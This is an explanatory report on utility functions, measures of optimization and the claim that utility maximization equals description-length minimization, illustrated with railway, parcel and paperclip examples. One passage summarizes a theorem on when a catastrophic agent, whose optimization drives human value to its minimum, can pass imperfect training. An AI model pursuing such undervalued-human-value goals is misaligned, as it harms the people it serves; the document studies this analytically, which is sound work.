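# Utility functions for agents with bounded or non-transformative goals

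## What a utility function is, and the claim that it narrows the world

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, giving higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what consumers choose, decision theorists use them to work out what a consistent person would choose under uncertainty, and artificial intelligence researchers use them to describe what an artificial agent pursues. The numbers represent preferences and need not measure pleasure, money, or any quantity inside the agent.

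Some writers on agency give the term a stronger meaning. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, starts from the intuition that optimization is "pushing the world into a small set of states" from any of a large number of starting points, and connects this to maximizing expected utility. On this view, a utility function describes the small set. This report uses "the compression claim" for the family of ideas on which having or maximizing a utility function means narrowing a large system to a small set of preferred states. The claim fits an agent that wants a particular house built, but it less obviously fits an agent that wants one lamp on and cares about nothing else, or one that wants everything left alone.

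### States, preferences and lotteries

A state is a complete description of a system at one moment, at a chosen level of detail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe two trains approaching a railway junction where an agent controls two switches. At this level of detail, the junction has four states: both trains go straight, only the second turns, only the first turns, or both turn and crash. The people in the example like the first state best, since needless turns slow the trains down, and they like the crash least. Cross and colleagues assign the four states the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, in that order.

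If all that matters is the order, the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 would do just as well. But when outcomes are uncertain, the two sets of numbers can lead to different choices, even though they rank the states in the same order. In decision theory, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and the expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a fault in the switches makes "both straight" a gamble, with a three-quarters chance of success and a one-quarter chance of the crash. With the first set of numbers, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.675, which is slightly worse than the 0.7 of safely turning the second train. With the second set, it has an expected utility of 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25, which is better than the 3 of the safe option.

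### What the representation theorems require

Two theorems tell us when preferences fit a utility function at all, one for preferences over sure outcomes and one for preferences over lotteries.

The ordinal theorem covers sure outcomes. The agent's preferences must be complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They must also be transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A cannot have a utility function, because A's number would have to be higher than itself. These two conditions suffice for a finite or countable set of outcomes. A continuum of outcomes requires further technical conditions. Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that a continuous utility function exists if, roughly, preferences also have no sudden jumps and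 the space of outcomes is not too large in a topological sense. The function represents only the order of the agent's preferences, so any renumbering that keeps the order represents the same preferences.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem covers lotteries. Completeness and transitivity must now hold for lotteries, and there are two further conditions:

- Continuity: if lottery L is better than M, and M better than N, then some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
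- Independence: if L is at least as good as M, then mixing each of them with the same third lottery, at the same odds, leaves the order as it was.

An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it maximized the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique, except that one can multiply it by a positive number or add a constant without changing any choice. So utilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 can become 90, 70, 40 and 0, but not 4, 3, 2 and 1.

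Neither theorem restricts how many outcomes can share the top rank, either explicitly or through the axioms. Given any finite set of outcomes and any non-empty part of it, T, an agent could care only whether the outcome lies in T, and so rank lotteries by the probability they give to T. Its preferences are complete and transitive because probabilities are numbers. They are continuous because mixing a lottery that has a high chance of T with one that has a low chance can produce any chance in between. They satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gap between their chances of T without reversing it. The function that gives 1 to every outcome in T and 0 to the rest is therefore a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, whether T contains one outcome in a trillion, all but one, or all of them, in which case the agent is indifferent to everything.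 At the junction, a signaller who cared only about avoiding the crash would have the utilities 1, 1, 1 and 0.

With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no best one. An agent that always wants another coin has a utility function but no preferred set of outcomes to steer towards. This can happen even when the utility function is bounded, meaning that its values cannot exceed some number. If *n* coins are worth $1 - 2^{-n}$, utility never reaches 1, yet every further coin is an improvement. Boundedness in this sense limits the utility values, but it doesn't imply that the agent will ever have enough coins.

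The writers who discuss the compression claim use a definition that doesn't add a size condition either. *Utility Functions*, an Alignment Forum reference entry by the users "Lauren (often wrong)", "Multicore" and colleagues, requires the agent to always prefer outcomes with higher utilities and the ordering to have no exploitable gaps. These are consistency requirements, and a signaller with utilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0 meets them.

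### Bits and entropy

These writers measure how small a set is in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) measured a choice among equally likely possibilities by the logarithm of their number, which is in bits when the base is two. A fair coin has two states and so carries one bit. A row of 100 coins has $2^{100}$ states, about 1.3 × 10^30, and carries 100 bits.

*Introduction to abstract entropy* (Altair, 2022) explains a bit as a halving. Each yes-or-no question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly removes one bit, so a hundred such questions identify the state of the hundred switches. A scrambled Rubik's Cube takes about 65. Because bits are logarithmic, a large narrowing can look small. Fixing the first ten of the hundred switches still leaves 90 of the 100 bits, but it rules out more than 99.9% of the states.

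When some states are more likely than others, counting them is no longer enough. Entropy is the uncertainty of a probability distribution over states, measured in bits:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The term $-\log_2 p(x)$ is also the number of bits used to label state $x$ in the code with the shortest average label. This code gives likely states short labels and unlikely states long ones, adding one bit each time the probability halves. Entropy is the average length of these labels. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, while Altair's example of a switch that is on in 99% of the possible states has about 0.08 bits by the formula.

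Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so it depends on whose uncertainty the distribution expresses. A coin lying on a table has an entropy of zero for the person looking at it and one bit for someone in the next room. Entropy also doesn't measure how good a state is. If a signaller knows for certain that the trains have crashed, the junction has zero entropy for that signaller.

### Two definitions of optimization

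The compression claim draws on two definitions of optimization. Optimization happens in the world, while a utility function is only a way of writing down preferences.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, wanted a number for how powerful an optimization process is. His recipe takes two inputs: the preference ordering of the agent, and a measure over the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be a simple count. One takes the state that the agent actually reached and finds the fraction of all states that rank at least as high. The optimization power in bits is minus the base-two logarithm of that fraction:

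$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of states at least as good as the one reached}}{\text{number of all states}}$$

For the railway junction, with each of the four states counted equally, the results are these.

| State reached | Share of states at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both straight | 1/4 | 2 |
| Only the second train turns | 2/4 | 1 |
| Only the first train turns | 3/4 | 0.42 |
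| Crash | 4/4 | 0 |

The whole table uses the same utility function, but the bits range from two to zero depending on where the trains end up. So Yudkowsky's number measures what was achieved, and the size of the best set determines only the number's maximum. For a hundred switches with a single best setting, the maximum is 100 bits.

The result also depends heavily on the measure, which Yudkowsky means to describe how likely the states would be with no optimizer present. If the switches at the junction would stand straight 90% of the time with nobody in charge, keeping both trains on the straight track counts as about 0.15 bits of optimization, compared with 2 bits under equal counting.

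Yudkowsky links this loosely to entropy. He imagines a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved. Forcing it into the good position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics then requires at least that much entropy to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy does not fall, but what he calls the entropy relative to a preference ordering does, because nobody cares about the photon. On his account, the second law would rule out optimization if agents didn't divide the world into variables they care about and a remainder that can absorb the disorder.

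A small target is not necessarily hard to reach. A reader objected that climbing the only hill seems less impressive than finding the highest peak among many, even if both summits cover the same share of the ground. Yudkowsky replied that this was a question about effort, and that his number is only the total measure of the states at least as good as the one reached, regardless of how a search would find them.

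*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system by how it changes over time. It is a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from any point in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations from outside along the way. Flint's main example is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, light, materials and a blueprint. The basin of attraction contains all the arrangements of lumber and living builders from which the work can go forward, and the target set contains the arrangements that include a house matching the blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and pulls down a wall, the builders put it up again the next day. But a disturbance that kills the builders or destroys the materials takes the system out of the basin for good.

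A computer program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting an estimate behaves in the same way. Someone can overwrite the estimate halfway through and the program still converges on the same answer, whereas overwriting a variable in most running programs has no effect or ruins the result. Billiard balls don't behave this way, because moving one ball a few inches changes where the balls come to rest.

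Flint finds two differences between his definition and Yudkowsky's. He looks at the whole system without first dividing it into an agent and a thing the agent works on. He also decides whether something is optimization by its robustness, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the result is. A third difference matters more for the compression claim. Flint's definition requires the target set to be small relative to the basin but doesn't require preferences, so a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley and a tree growing to its full height both qualify. Yudkowsky's definition requires preferences but sets no minimum achievement, so an outcome that beats only a handful of alternatives scores close to zero.

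Neither definition has settled what counts as optimization. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail says that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, and lists problematic cases. One is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a tiny region when it could otherwise end up almost anywhere. Hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer, so greatly restricting where a system can go is not sufficient for optimization as people ordinarily understand it.

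Cross and colleagues, all of whom belong to the same group, manage without any reference to a small set. Their optimizer is a rule that turns an initial distribution over states into a new one, given a value function and a degree of optimizing power. The main condition is that, as power grows without limit, the probability of landing above any value short of the maximum approaches one. Nothing in this limits how many states attain the maximum. One of their theorems in fact treats that number as a variable. They consider a finite world in which human values run from 0 to 1 and take at least three different levels, and in which training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from the human ones on at most a fraction β of the states. A catastrophic agent, one whose optimization drives human value to its minimum, can slip through exactly when β is at least

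$$\frac{\text{number of perfect states} + 1}{\text{number of all states}}$$

where a perfect state is one with a human value of 1. The reason is that a catastrophic agent must undervalue every perfect state, or else optimization might land on one, and must also overvalue at least one terrible state. In a world of 100 states with one perfect state, an error rate of 2% is enough for catastrophe. With 60 perfect states it takes 61%. A theorem of this kind would have little point if value functions had small best sets by definition.

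### Four versions of the compression claim

The phrase "narrowing the world" can stand for at least four different statements:

1. Every utility function ranks only a small set of states best.
2. Maximizing utility reduces the number or the entropy of the possible states.
3. One can rewrite the maximization of utility as the shortening of a description under some code.
4. Optimization, as distinct from having a utility function, means reaching a small target set.

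Version 1 is only about preferences, so it would have to hold even for an agent that can't act. It is false as a universal statement, because the set T above can be as large as one likes. This does not rule out the weaker claim that the goals people actually have, or would give to a machine, tend to pick out few states.

Version 2 is about effects, so it makes sense only as a comparison between the distribution before the agent acts and the one after. It can hold at the junction. Cross and colleagues describe a "Boltzmann optimizer", which multiplies the probability of each state by $e^{kg}$, where *g* is the state's value and *k* the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If all four states start out equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. With the values 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 and a power of 10, the state with both trains going straight ends up with a probability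 of about 88%, and the entropy drops to about 0.58 bits. This one example doesn't show whether entropy must drop for every utility function and every starting distribution.

Version 3 is a mathematical equivalence, which Wentworth proves by choosing a code that gives shorter labels to states with higher utility. The length of a label depends on the code, and a state can have a short label without being one of only a few states. Readers can easily mistake version 3 for version 2 because "compression" suggests that something has become smaller.

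Version 4 is a proposal about how to use the word "optimization", and it is true by stipulation under Flint's definition. Accepting it doesn't change the utility function. It would only mean that an agent with a very broad target can maximize its utility without counting as an optimizer.

### Bounded and non-transformative goals

Agents that want little, or want little to change, are the hardest cases for these statements. A goal is satiable if the agent can achieve it fully, after which no further change is an improvement. It is limited in scope if it depends on only a small part of the system or a short stretch of time. A bounded goal is one that is satiable, limited in scope, or both. For example, if an agent facing the row of a hundred switches wants switch 17 on and is indifferent to the other ninety-nine, its goal is both satiable and limited in scope. A goal can also have only one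 of these properties. Wanting all hundred switches on is satiable, but it depends on the whole row. Wanting a single bank balance to be as high as possible is limited in scope, but it is not satiable because a higher balance is always better.

A non-transformative goal is one that doesn't call for changing the system. The agent may want to preserve a state, such as the positions in which it found the switches. This kind of goal refers to a baseline, the situation against which we measure the agent's effect. Or the agent may want to follow a rule of conduct, such as never touching switch 17. The utility function then has to rank histories, which are whole sequences of states and actions, because an agent that flips switch 17 and then flips it back has broken the rule even though every switch ends up where it started.

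## Rewriting utility maximization as shorter description

Version 3 of the compression claim says that maximizing utility amounts to shortening a description under some code. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* proves this for any utility function over a finite set of states in a few lines of algebra. The connection between a shorter description and a narrower world is harder to work out.

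### Code length and KL divergence

A code labels each state with a string of 0s and 1s, and the best code gives the shortest labels to the most likely states. Suppose a depot's records show that half of its parcels arrive today, a quarter arrive tomorrow, an eighth go back to the sender and an eighth get lost. The depot can label these outcomes 0, 10, 110 and 111. No label is the beginning of another, so a reader can tell where each one ends in a long string of them. The average label length is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. This equals the entropy of the outcome, and no other such code has a lower average.

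The ideal code length for a state with probability *p* is $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is often not a whole number, but encoding many parcels together can bring the average length per parcel as close to the ideal as one likes.

Now suppose a second depot, where all four fates are equally likely, borrows the first depot's code. Its average label has (1 + 2 + 3 + 3)/4 = 2.25 bits, although a code built for this depot would need only 2. The extra 0.25 bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If *p* is the distribution the states really follow and *q* the one behind the code, it is

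$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

and the average label length is the entropy of *p* plus this amount. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The order matters. A depot that loses every parcel pays 3 extra bits per parcel if it uses the first depot's code, since it could have used a label of no length at all. But a code built for a depot that loses everything has no labels for the other three fates, so in the other direction the divergence is infinite.

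### From a utility function to a code

Wentworth deliberately uses a mismatched code. He defines two models, each a probability distribution over states. The first, $M_1$, gives the probabilities that result from the agent's choice, so it changes when the choice changes. The second, $M_2$, stays fixed and is used only to define the code. In a comment, he adds that $M_1$ is an outside observer's model, that $M_2$ describes what the world is being optimized towards, and that neither is the agent's own model of the world. The definition doesn't require a separate agent. A physical system whose settings drift over time fits it if each new setting lowers the expected code length.

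To get $M_2$ from a utility function *u*, one picks any positive number α and gives each state the weight $e^{\alpha u(x)}$. The weights are positive even where utility is negative, and better states have larger ones. Dividing by their sum, *Z*, turns them into probabilities:

$$P(x\mid M_2) = \frac{e^{\alpha u(x)}}{Z}$$

The label for state *x* then has this many bits:

$$-\log_2 P(x\mid M_2) = \log_2 Z - (\alpha\log_2 e)\,u(x)$$

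Averaging over the states that the agent's choice might produce gives

$$\text{expected code length} = \log_2 Z - (\alpha\log_2 e)\times\text{expected utility}$$

The agent's actions don't affect $\log_2 Z$, and the factor in front of expected utility is positive. Ranking all actions from shortest to longest expected label therefore gives the same order as ranking them from highest to lowest expected utility.

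The translation also works in reverse. For any $M_2$ that gives every state nonzero probability, $\log P(x\mid M_2)$ is a utility function, and maximizing its expectation minimizes the expected code length. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the preferences it represents. The code length is the negative of a utility function rescaled and shifted in this way, so the equivalence leaves the agent's preferences unchanged.

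The conversion is older than Wentworth's post. *A conversion between utility and information* (2009) contains the same exponential formula, with a constant chosen to make the probabilities sum to one. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) derives the logarithm from three requirements: only differences in utility matter, gains in utility add up, and better events get more probability. The last requirement is a substantive assumption about decision-makers. Wentworth doesn't need it, because he only constructs a code and doesn't claim that anyone expects good events to be likely.

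### Four fates of a parcel

Suppose an agent assigns utility 2 to a parcel arriving today, 1 to it arriving tomorrow, and 0 to it being returned or lost. Setting α to $\ln 2$, about 0.69, makes the weights $2^{u}$.

| State | Utility | Weight | Probability under $M_2$ | Label | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives today | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Arrives tomorrow | 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| Goes back to the sender | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
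| Gets lost | 0 | 1 | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

These labels are the same as the first depot's, but they come from preferences. Each label's length is 3 minus the utility of its state. The probability of 1/2 for "arrives today" reflects preference rather than a forecast, so it would be the same even if the parcel could not arrive today.

Wentworth then splits the expected code length into the entropy of the outcome and the KL divergence of the outcome's distribution from $M_2$. (His formula has the two distributions in the opposite order, as Leon Lang remarked in a review of the post.) The next table shows this split for five situations the parcel might be in.

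| Situation | Expected utility | Expected code length | Entropy | KL divergence from $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly lost | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| All four fates equally likely | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Same probabilities as $M_2$ | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| Today or tomorrow, at even odds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Certainly today | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, expected utility and expected code length add up to 3, which illustrates version 3 of the claim. The table also contains a counterexample to version 2, on which maximizing utility reduces the number or the entropy of the possible states. Suppose the parcel is certain to stay lost unless the agent hands it to a courier, who will deliver it today or tomorrow with equal probability. Handing it over cuts the expected code length from 3 bits to 1.5, but raises the entropy from 0 to 1 bit and the number of possible states from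 one to two.

This agent has maximized utility even though a delivery certain to come today would be better still, because an agent maximizes over the actions it has, and this one has only the courier. Version 2 would still fail if the agent had more control. If the agent could guarantee delivery today, the entropy would be zero both before and after the choice, so there would be no reduction.

An anonymous commenter on the post thought that only the entropy term mattered, because an agent with complete control would put all the probability on the best state, leaving no entropy. Wentworth answered that the KL term determines which state the agent picks. The table supports him, since a parcel that is certainly lost and one that certainly arrives today both have zero entropy, and the 2-bit difference in their code lengths is all KL divergence.

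Wentworth reads the two terms as two parts of the objective, making the outcome more predictable and making its distribution resemble $M_2$. The split is algebraically correct, but a utility maximizer only has to reduce the sum of the two terms, and either term can rise while the sum falls. For example, handing the parcel to the courier makes the outcome less predictable. And if the parcel starts with exactly the probabilities in $M_2$, guaranteeing delivery today moves the distribution away from $M_2$, increasing the divergence from 0 to 1, while expected utility rises from 1.25 to 2.

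### Holding the entropy fixed

The phrase "make the world look like $M_2$" is accurate when the agent can't change the entropy of the outcome. If the parcel's fate has an entropy of 1.75 bits whatever the agent does, the expected code length is at least 1.75 bits, with equality only when the distribution matches $M_2$. Wentworth has thermodynamics in mind, where an agent often can't lower the total entropy.

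He also describes a way to treat any problem as if its entropy were fixed. Suppose an agent can determine some quantity by either flipping a coin or rolling a die. The die roll has about 2.58 bits of entropy, and the coin flip has 1. One can redescribe the situation so that both always happen, the state includes both results, and the agent chooses only which result to copy into the quantity it cares about. The total entropy is then about 3.58 bits whichever it chooses.

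Edouard Harris worked out a general version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. In the parcel example, the description of the state can include a coin, which someone tosses if the parcel stays lost and lays heads up if the courier takes it. The preferences ignore the coin, so the new $M_2$ treats it as fair and independent of the parcel, which adds one bit to every label. The expected code length now falls from 4 bits to 2.5, the same saving of 1.5 bits as before. But the entropy is 1 bit in both cases, so the whole saving comes from the KL divergence, which falls from 3 bits to 1.5.

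The construction works, and it also counts against version 2. The agent has the same preferences and makes the same choice in both descriptions, yet the entropy rises by a bit in one and stays the same in the other. If someone tossed two coins instead of one for the lost parcel, and placed both heads up for the courier, the entropy would fall from 2 bits to 1. So whether maximizing utility lowers the entropy depends partly on which variables we count, and the utility function doesn't specify them.

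### Indifference, and the free choice of α

Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens to the parcel and gives all four states the same utility. The weights are then equal, so each state has probability 1/4 under $M_2$ and a 2-bit label. The expected code length is 2 bits whatever happens to the parcel, so no action can shorten it. If the parcel is certain to be lost, for example, the entropy is zero and the divergence is 2 bits. If all four states are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits and the divergence is zero.

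The equivalence still holds here, since an agent that can't increase its utility also can't shorten the description. Version 3 therefore can't support version 1, the claim that every utility function ranks only a small set of states best. Any utility function over a finite set of states can be translated into code lengths, including one that ranks all states equally and one that ranks three quarters of them best.

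The number of bits saved is also partly arbitrary, because it is proportional to α, and α could have been any positive number. Doubling α in the parcel example makes the weights 16, 4, 1 and 1. The labels are now about 0.46, 2.46, 4.46 and 4.46 bits long, and handing the parcel to the courier saves 3 bits instead of 1.5. With a tenth of the original α, it saves 0.15 bits. The agent makes the same choices in all three cases, and the parcel's fate gains one bit of entropy each time. The theorem in *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) forces utility to be a logarithm of probability, but it still leaves α as an arbitrary positive constant.

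*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that if we measure optimization this way with base-2 weights, the extra bits that one action achieves over another are just its extra units of expected utility. This is because switching from utility to code length only flips the utility function's sign and shifts it by a constant. Multiplying the utility function by ten therefore also multiplies the bits by ten.

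Wentworth seems to hope for more than this. Replying to a critic, he pointed out that a utility function alone doesn't make a change large or small, because one can rescale it at will, and he said that optimization as compression does provide such a measure. Expected code length can't provide it, because α can be rescaled just as freely. Yudkowsky's count of the states at least as good as the one reached avoids this problem, because it depends only on the ranking and on how one weighs the states. In the parcel example, the two measures agree only because of the chosen scale. If the four fates count equally, delivery today scores 2 bits, delivery tomorrow 1 and the other two fates 0, which are also the savings in code length relative to a lost parcel. Doubling α raises the savings to 4 and 2 bits but leaves Yudkowsky's scores unchanged.

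When α is very large, $M_2$ puts nearly all its probability on the best states and divides it equally among them, so they form something like a target set. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* describes the same limit, though its α is the inverse of Wentworth's and has to shrink towards zero. This set isn't necessarily small, since it contains only one state for the parcel but all four for the indifferent agent. For any finite α, $M_2$ also gives some probability to every other state, however bad.

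### Unbounded utility

All of this requires the weights to have a finite sum, which they always do when there are finitely many states. Daniel Kokotajlo raised the case where the sum is not finite in a comment on Wentworth's post. No label can have fewer than zero bits, so there is a limit to how well an agent that minimizes bits can do. An agent that wants as many paperclips or as much pleasure as possible has no such limit, so he asked how the two could be equivalent.

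Rohin Shah replied that the higher utility can go, the larger the world must be, and so the more bits it takes to describe the world before anyone has improved it. If there is room for only 10 paperclips, perhaps the unimproved world takes 100 bits to describe and the best one takes 1. If there is room for $10^{100}$, the unimproved world might take $10^{101}$ bits, and the best one still takes 1. Raising the maximum utility therefore lengthens the description of the unimproved world, and the best world never has to take fewer than zero bits.

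Weights of $2^{u}$, with one unit of utility per paperclip, show the same pattern. In a world with room for 10 paperclips, the label for 10 clips is about 1 bit long and the label for none is about 11. In a world with room for 1,000, the same labels are about 991 and 1,001 bits long. Both labels are about 990 bits longer, but the difference between them is still 10 bits.

Wentworth also replied that the problem disappears when there are finitely many states, and that one can usually treat an infinite world as the limit of larger and larger finite ones. Kokotajlo objected that the number of paperclips doesn't seem to have a maximum, and asked what taking such a limit would mean. Wentworth explained that in the limit the weights no longer have a finite sum, so they form an improper distribution. Every state then takes infinitely many bits to describe, but the differences between states stay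 finite, so one state can take exactly 10 bits more than another. Information theory treats real numbers similarly, since writing one down exactly would also take infinitely many bits.

This preserves the ranking, but the lengths no longer come from a code. The differences in length are differences in utility, multiplied by a constant and with the sign reversed. Another commenter, Sonata Green, showed why no code can produce them. Suppose someone wants a wall with as many pigeonholes as possible. Each extra hole has to shorten the label. If the label for a plain wall has 50 bits, only 50 shorter whole-number lengths are available, so none is left by the fifty-first hole. Fractional lengths don't help, because at most $2^{50}$ states can have ideal labels of 50 bits or fewer.

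A bounded utility function can fail in the same way. If *n* coins are worth $1 - 2^{-n}$, as in the earlier example, the weights don't shrink towards zero, so their sum is infinite. The same happens if an agent wants at least one coin and doesn't care about having more, because infinitely many states satisfy it equally well. A utility function with no lower limit, however, can avoid this problem. If a gardener loses one unit of utility for each weed, the weights for zero, one, two and more weeds are 1, ½, ¼ and so on. These sum to 2, and the labels are 1, 2, 3 and more bits long. The equivalence depends on whether the weights have a finite sum, which is a different question from whether utility is bounded or whether the agent can ever have enough.

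### The preference term in active inference

Wentworth ended his post by guessing that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had probably said all this already. For the core of the equivalence, the guess was right. Friston's theory of active inference describes perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. An agent in this theory chooses the course of action with the lowest "expected free energy". Kaplan and Friston (2018), in *Planning and navigation as active inference*, write it in a form that amounts to

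$$G = -(\text{expected information gain}) - \mathbb{E}[\ln P(o)]$$

where *o* is an observed outcome and *P* represents the agent's preferences as a probability distribution. The second term, including its minus sign, is an expected code length, with *P* in the role of $M_2$ and natural logarithms in place of bits. A commenter called mattmacdermott pointed out the match under Wentworth's post. It is also standard within the field. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) notes that removing the information-seeking part of expected free energy leaves expected utility, and *Active Inference with People* (2026) describes the preference term as expected utility with a reward of $\log p^*(y)$, where $p^*$ is the preferred distribution over outcomes *y*.

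Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, answers an objection to writing preferences as probabilities. Someone born into poverty may find it very probable that they will go without basic goods, but that doesn't make going without them desirable. He answers that if theorists may choose the probabilities to fit the utilities, the scheme is a "notational variant of Bayesian decision theory". It can still make distinctive predictions where probabilities and utilities differ, or where the rewriting leads to different approximate algorithms or a different implementation in the brain. The same applies to $M_2$, which encodes a preference whether or not anyone believes it.

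The match covers only the preference term, and the scale of the preferences matters in the full theory but not for Wentworth. In *Scene Construction, Visual Foraging, and Active Inference*, a simulated agent looks around a scene and then classifies it. A correct answer has utility 2, so the agent expects to be told it is right $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as it expects an ordinary visual cue. Doubling all the utilities would raise this ratio to about 55 without changing the order of the outcomes. But it would also give the preferences more weight relative to information gain, so the agent might stop looking sooner.

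*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes a second difference. When the agent can observe the state directly, expected free energy reduces to the KL divergence from the preferred distribution. This divergence is the expected code length minus the entropy, so the agent favours actions that leave future states more uncertain. Suppose it must choose between delivery that is certain to come today and an even chance of today or tomorrow. It would take the gamble, which scores 0.5 in the last column of the table above, against 1 for the certainty, whereas a utility maximizer would choose the certainty. If α is doubled from its original value, the two options tie at about 0.46 bits each, and above that the KL-minimizing agent also prefers the certainty.

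Da Costa and colleagues prove that this holds in general. As their version of α grows without limit, the sequences of actions that minimize expected free energy also maximize expected reward. When several sequences tie for the highest expected reward, the agent picks the one that leaves the future states most uncertain. An agent that must revise its plan as events unfold needs a recursive version of the method to act optimally more than one step ahead.

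## Goals that most states satisfy

Any utility function over finitely many states translates into code lengths, whether the agent ranks one state best or many. Agents with bounded goals are natural candidates for having large sets of best states, but people use "bounded" in at least three senses, and a goal can be bounded in one of them and still have only one best state.

### Three senses of "bounded"

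Suppose a shelf has 100 boxes, each either empty or holding one paperclip. The shelf has $2^{100}$ states, one for each pattern of full and empty boxes. Let *n* be the number of clips.

As in the earlier coin example, an agent with the utility $1-2^{-n}$ has a bounded utility function but always wants more. It therefore ranks only the full shelf best, which is one state in $2^{100}$. An agent whose utility is *n* ranks the patterns in the same order, so the bound does not add any best states. It only changes how the agent chooses between gambles. If each agent can have one clip for certain or toss a coin for 100 clips or none, the agent with utility *n* tosses the coin, since the toss has an expected utility of 50 and the certain clip a utility of 1. The bounded agent keeps the certain clip, which is worth 0.5 to it, while the toss is worth just under 0.5.

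An agent with the utility min(*n*, 10) gains one unit per clip up to ten and nothing after that. Its goal is satiable, and it ranks every pattern with at least ten clips best. Almost all patterns meet this threshold, since only about 2.1 × 10^12 of the 1.27 × 10^30 patterns have fewer than ten clips, or fewer than two in a billion billion.

An agent that cares only whether box 1 holds a clip has a goal that is both limited in scope and satiable. The goal fixes one of the 100 bits and leaves the other 99 free, so there are $2^{99}$ best states, half of the total.

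A satiable goal can still have a small target. An agent that wants exactly ten clips can get everything it wants, but only about 1.7 × 10^13 patterns satisfy that goal. Requiring one of those patterns narrows the possibilities by about 56 bits.

If a goal's scope is limited to *k* of the boxes, at least one of the $2^k$ settings of those boxes is best, and it can be combined with any setting of the rest. The best states therefore make up at least $1/2^k$ of the total, so achieving the goal never takes more than *k* bits. This minimum is half of all states when *k* is 1, but it is too small to be useful when *k* is 100.

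### Liking three quarters of all states

The main counterexample to the compression claim comes from a commenter called localdeity, writing under *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*. Take a world with $2^{100}$ states and an agent that assigns utility 0 to $2^{98}$ of them, chosen at random, and utility 1 to all the others. If the world could be in any state to begin with, then getting it into a state the agent likes narrows it by

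$$-\log_2\frac{2^{100}-2^{98}}{2^{100}} = -\log_2\frac{3}{4} \approx 0.415 \text{ bits}$$

Labelling one of the liked states still takes about 99.58 bits, and localdeity remarks that in practice one would probably go on using 100.

Choosing the disliked states at random makes the goal complicated. If the agent instead disliked exactly the states in which boxes 1 and 2 are both empty, it would still dislike a quarter of all states, but its goal would depend on only two boxes. A random quarter has no pattern to exploit, so the goal depends on all 100 bits, and specifying it would almost certainly take a nearly complete list, around 10^30 bits long. A goal can therefore be enormously complicated even when most states satisfy it. The narrowing can also be far smaller than 0.415 bits. An agent that dislikes only one of the $2^{100}$ states needs a narrowing of about 10^-30 bits.

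The example refutes version 1 of the compression claim, which says that every utility function ranks only a small set of states best. It counts less against version 2, which says that maximizing utility reduces the number or the entropy of the possible states. localdeity accepts that optimizing always shrinks the state space and objects only that the shrinking can be arbitrarily small. That concedes too much, because handing the parcel to the courier enlarged the set of possible states.

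Versions 3 and 4 are untouched, although Flint's definition of optimization gives no size at which a target stops being small.

localdeity also thinks that most real utility functions are much more constraining than this one. Of all the ways to arrange the atoms in a human body, only a tiny fraction make a living human. This is the weaker claim that people's actual goals tend to pick out few states, and the counterexample gives no reason to doubt it.

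### What a small number of bits is good for

Wentworth replied that the small number was "a feature, not a bug". An agent that likes three quarters of all states is easy to satisfy. Other agents probably have to give up very little to satisfy it, which is useful to know when making a deal with it.

If two agents each dislike only a quarter of the states, their dislikes together cover at most half of the space, so at least half of all states are possible deals that suit both. With a third such agent, at least a quarter of the states still suit everyone. It takes at least four such agents for their dislikes to rule out every state. By contrast, two agents that each want one particular state, chosen independently, will almost certainly want different ones. These results depend only on the sizes of the sets, so someone can work them out without knowing anything else about what the agents want.

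Bits measure ease exactly when an agent can only draw states at random, each with the same chance, and check whether it likes the result. The average number of draws it needs is one divided by the share of states it likes, which is 2 raised to the number of bits. localdeity's agent needs 4/3 draws on average, while an agent that wants only one particular state needs $2^{100}$.

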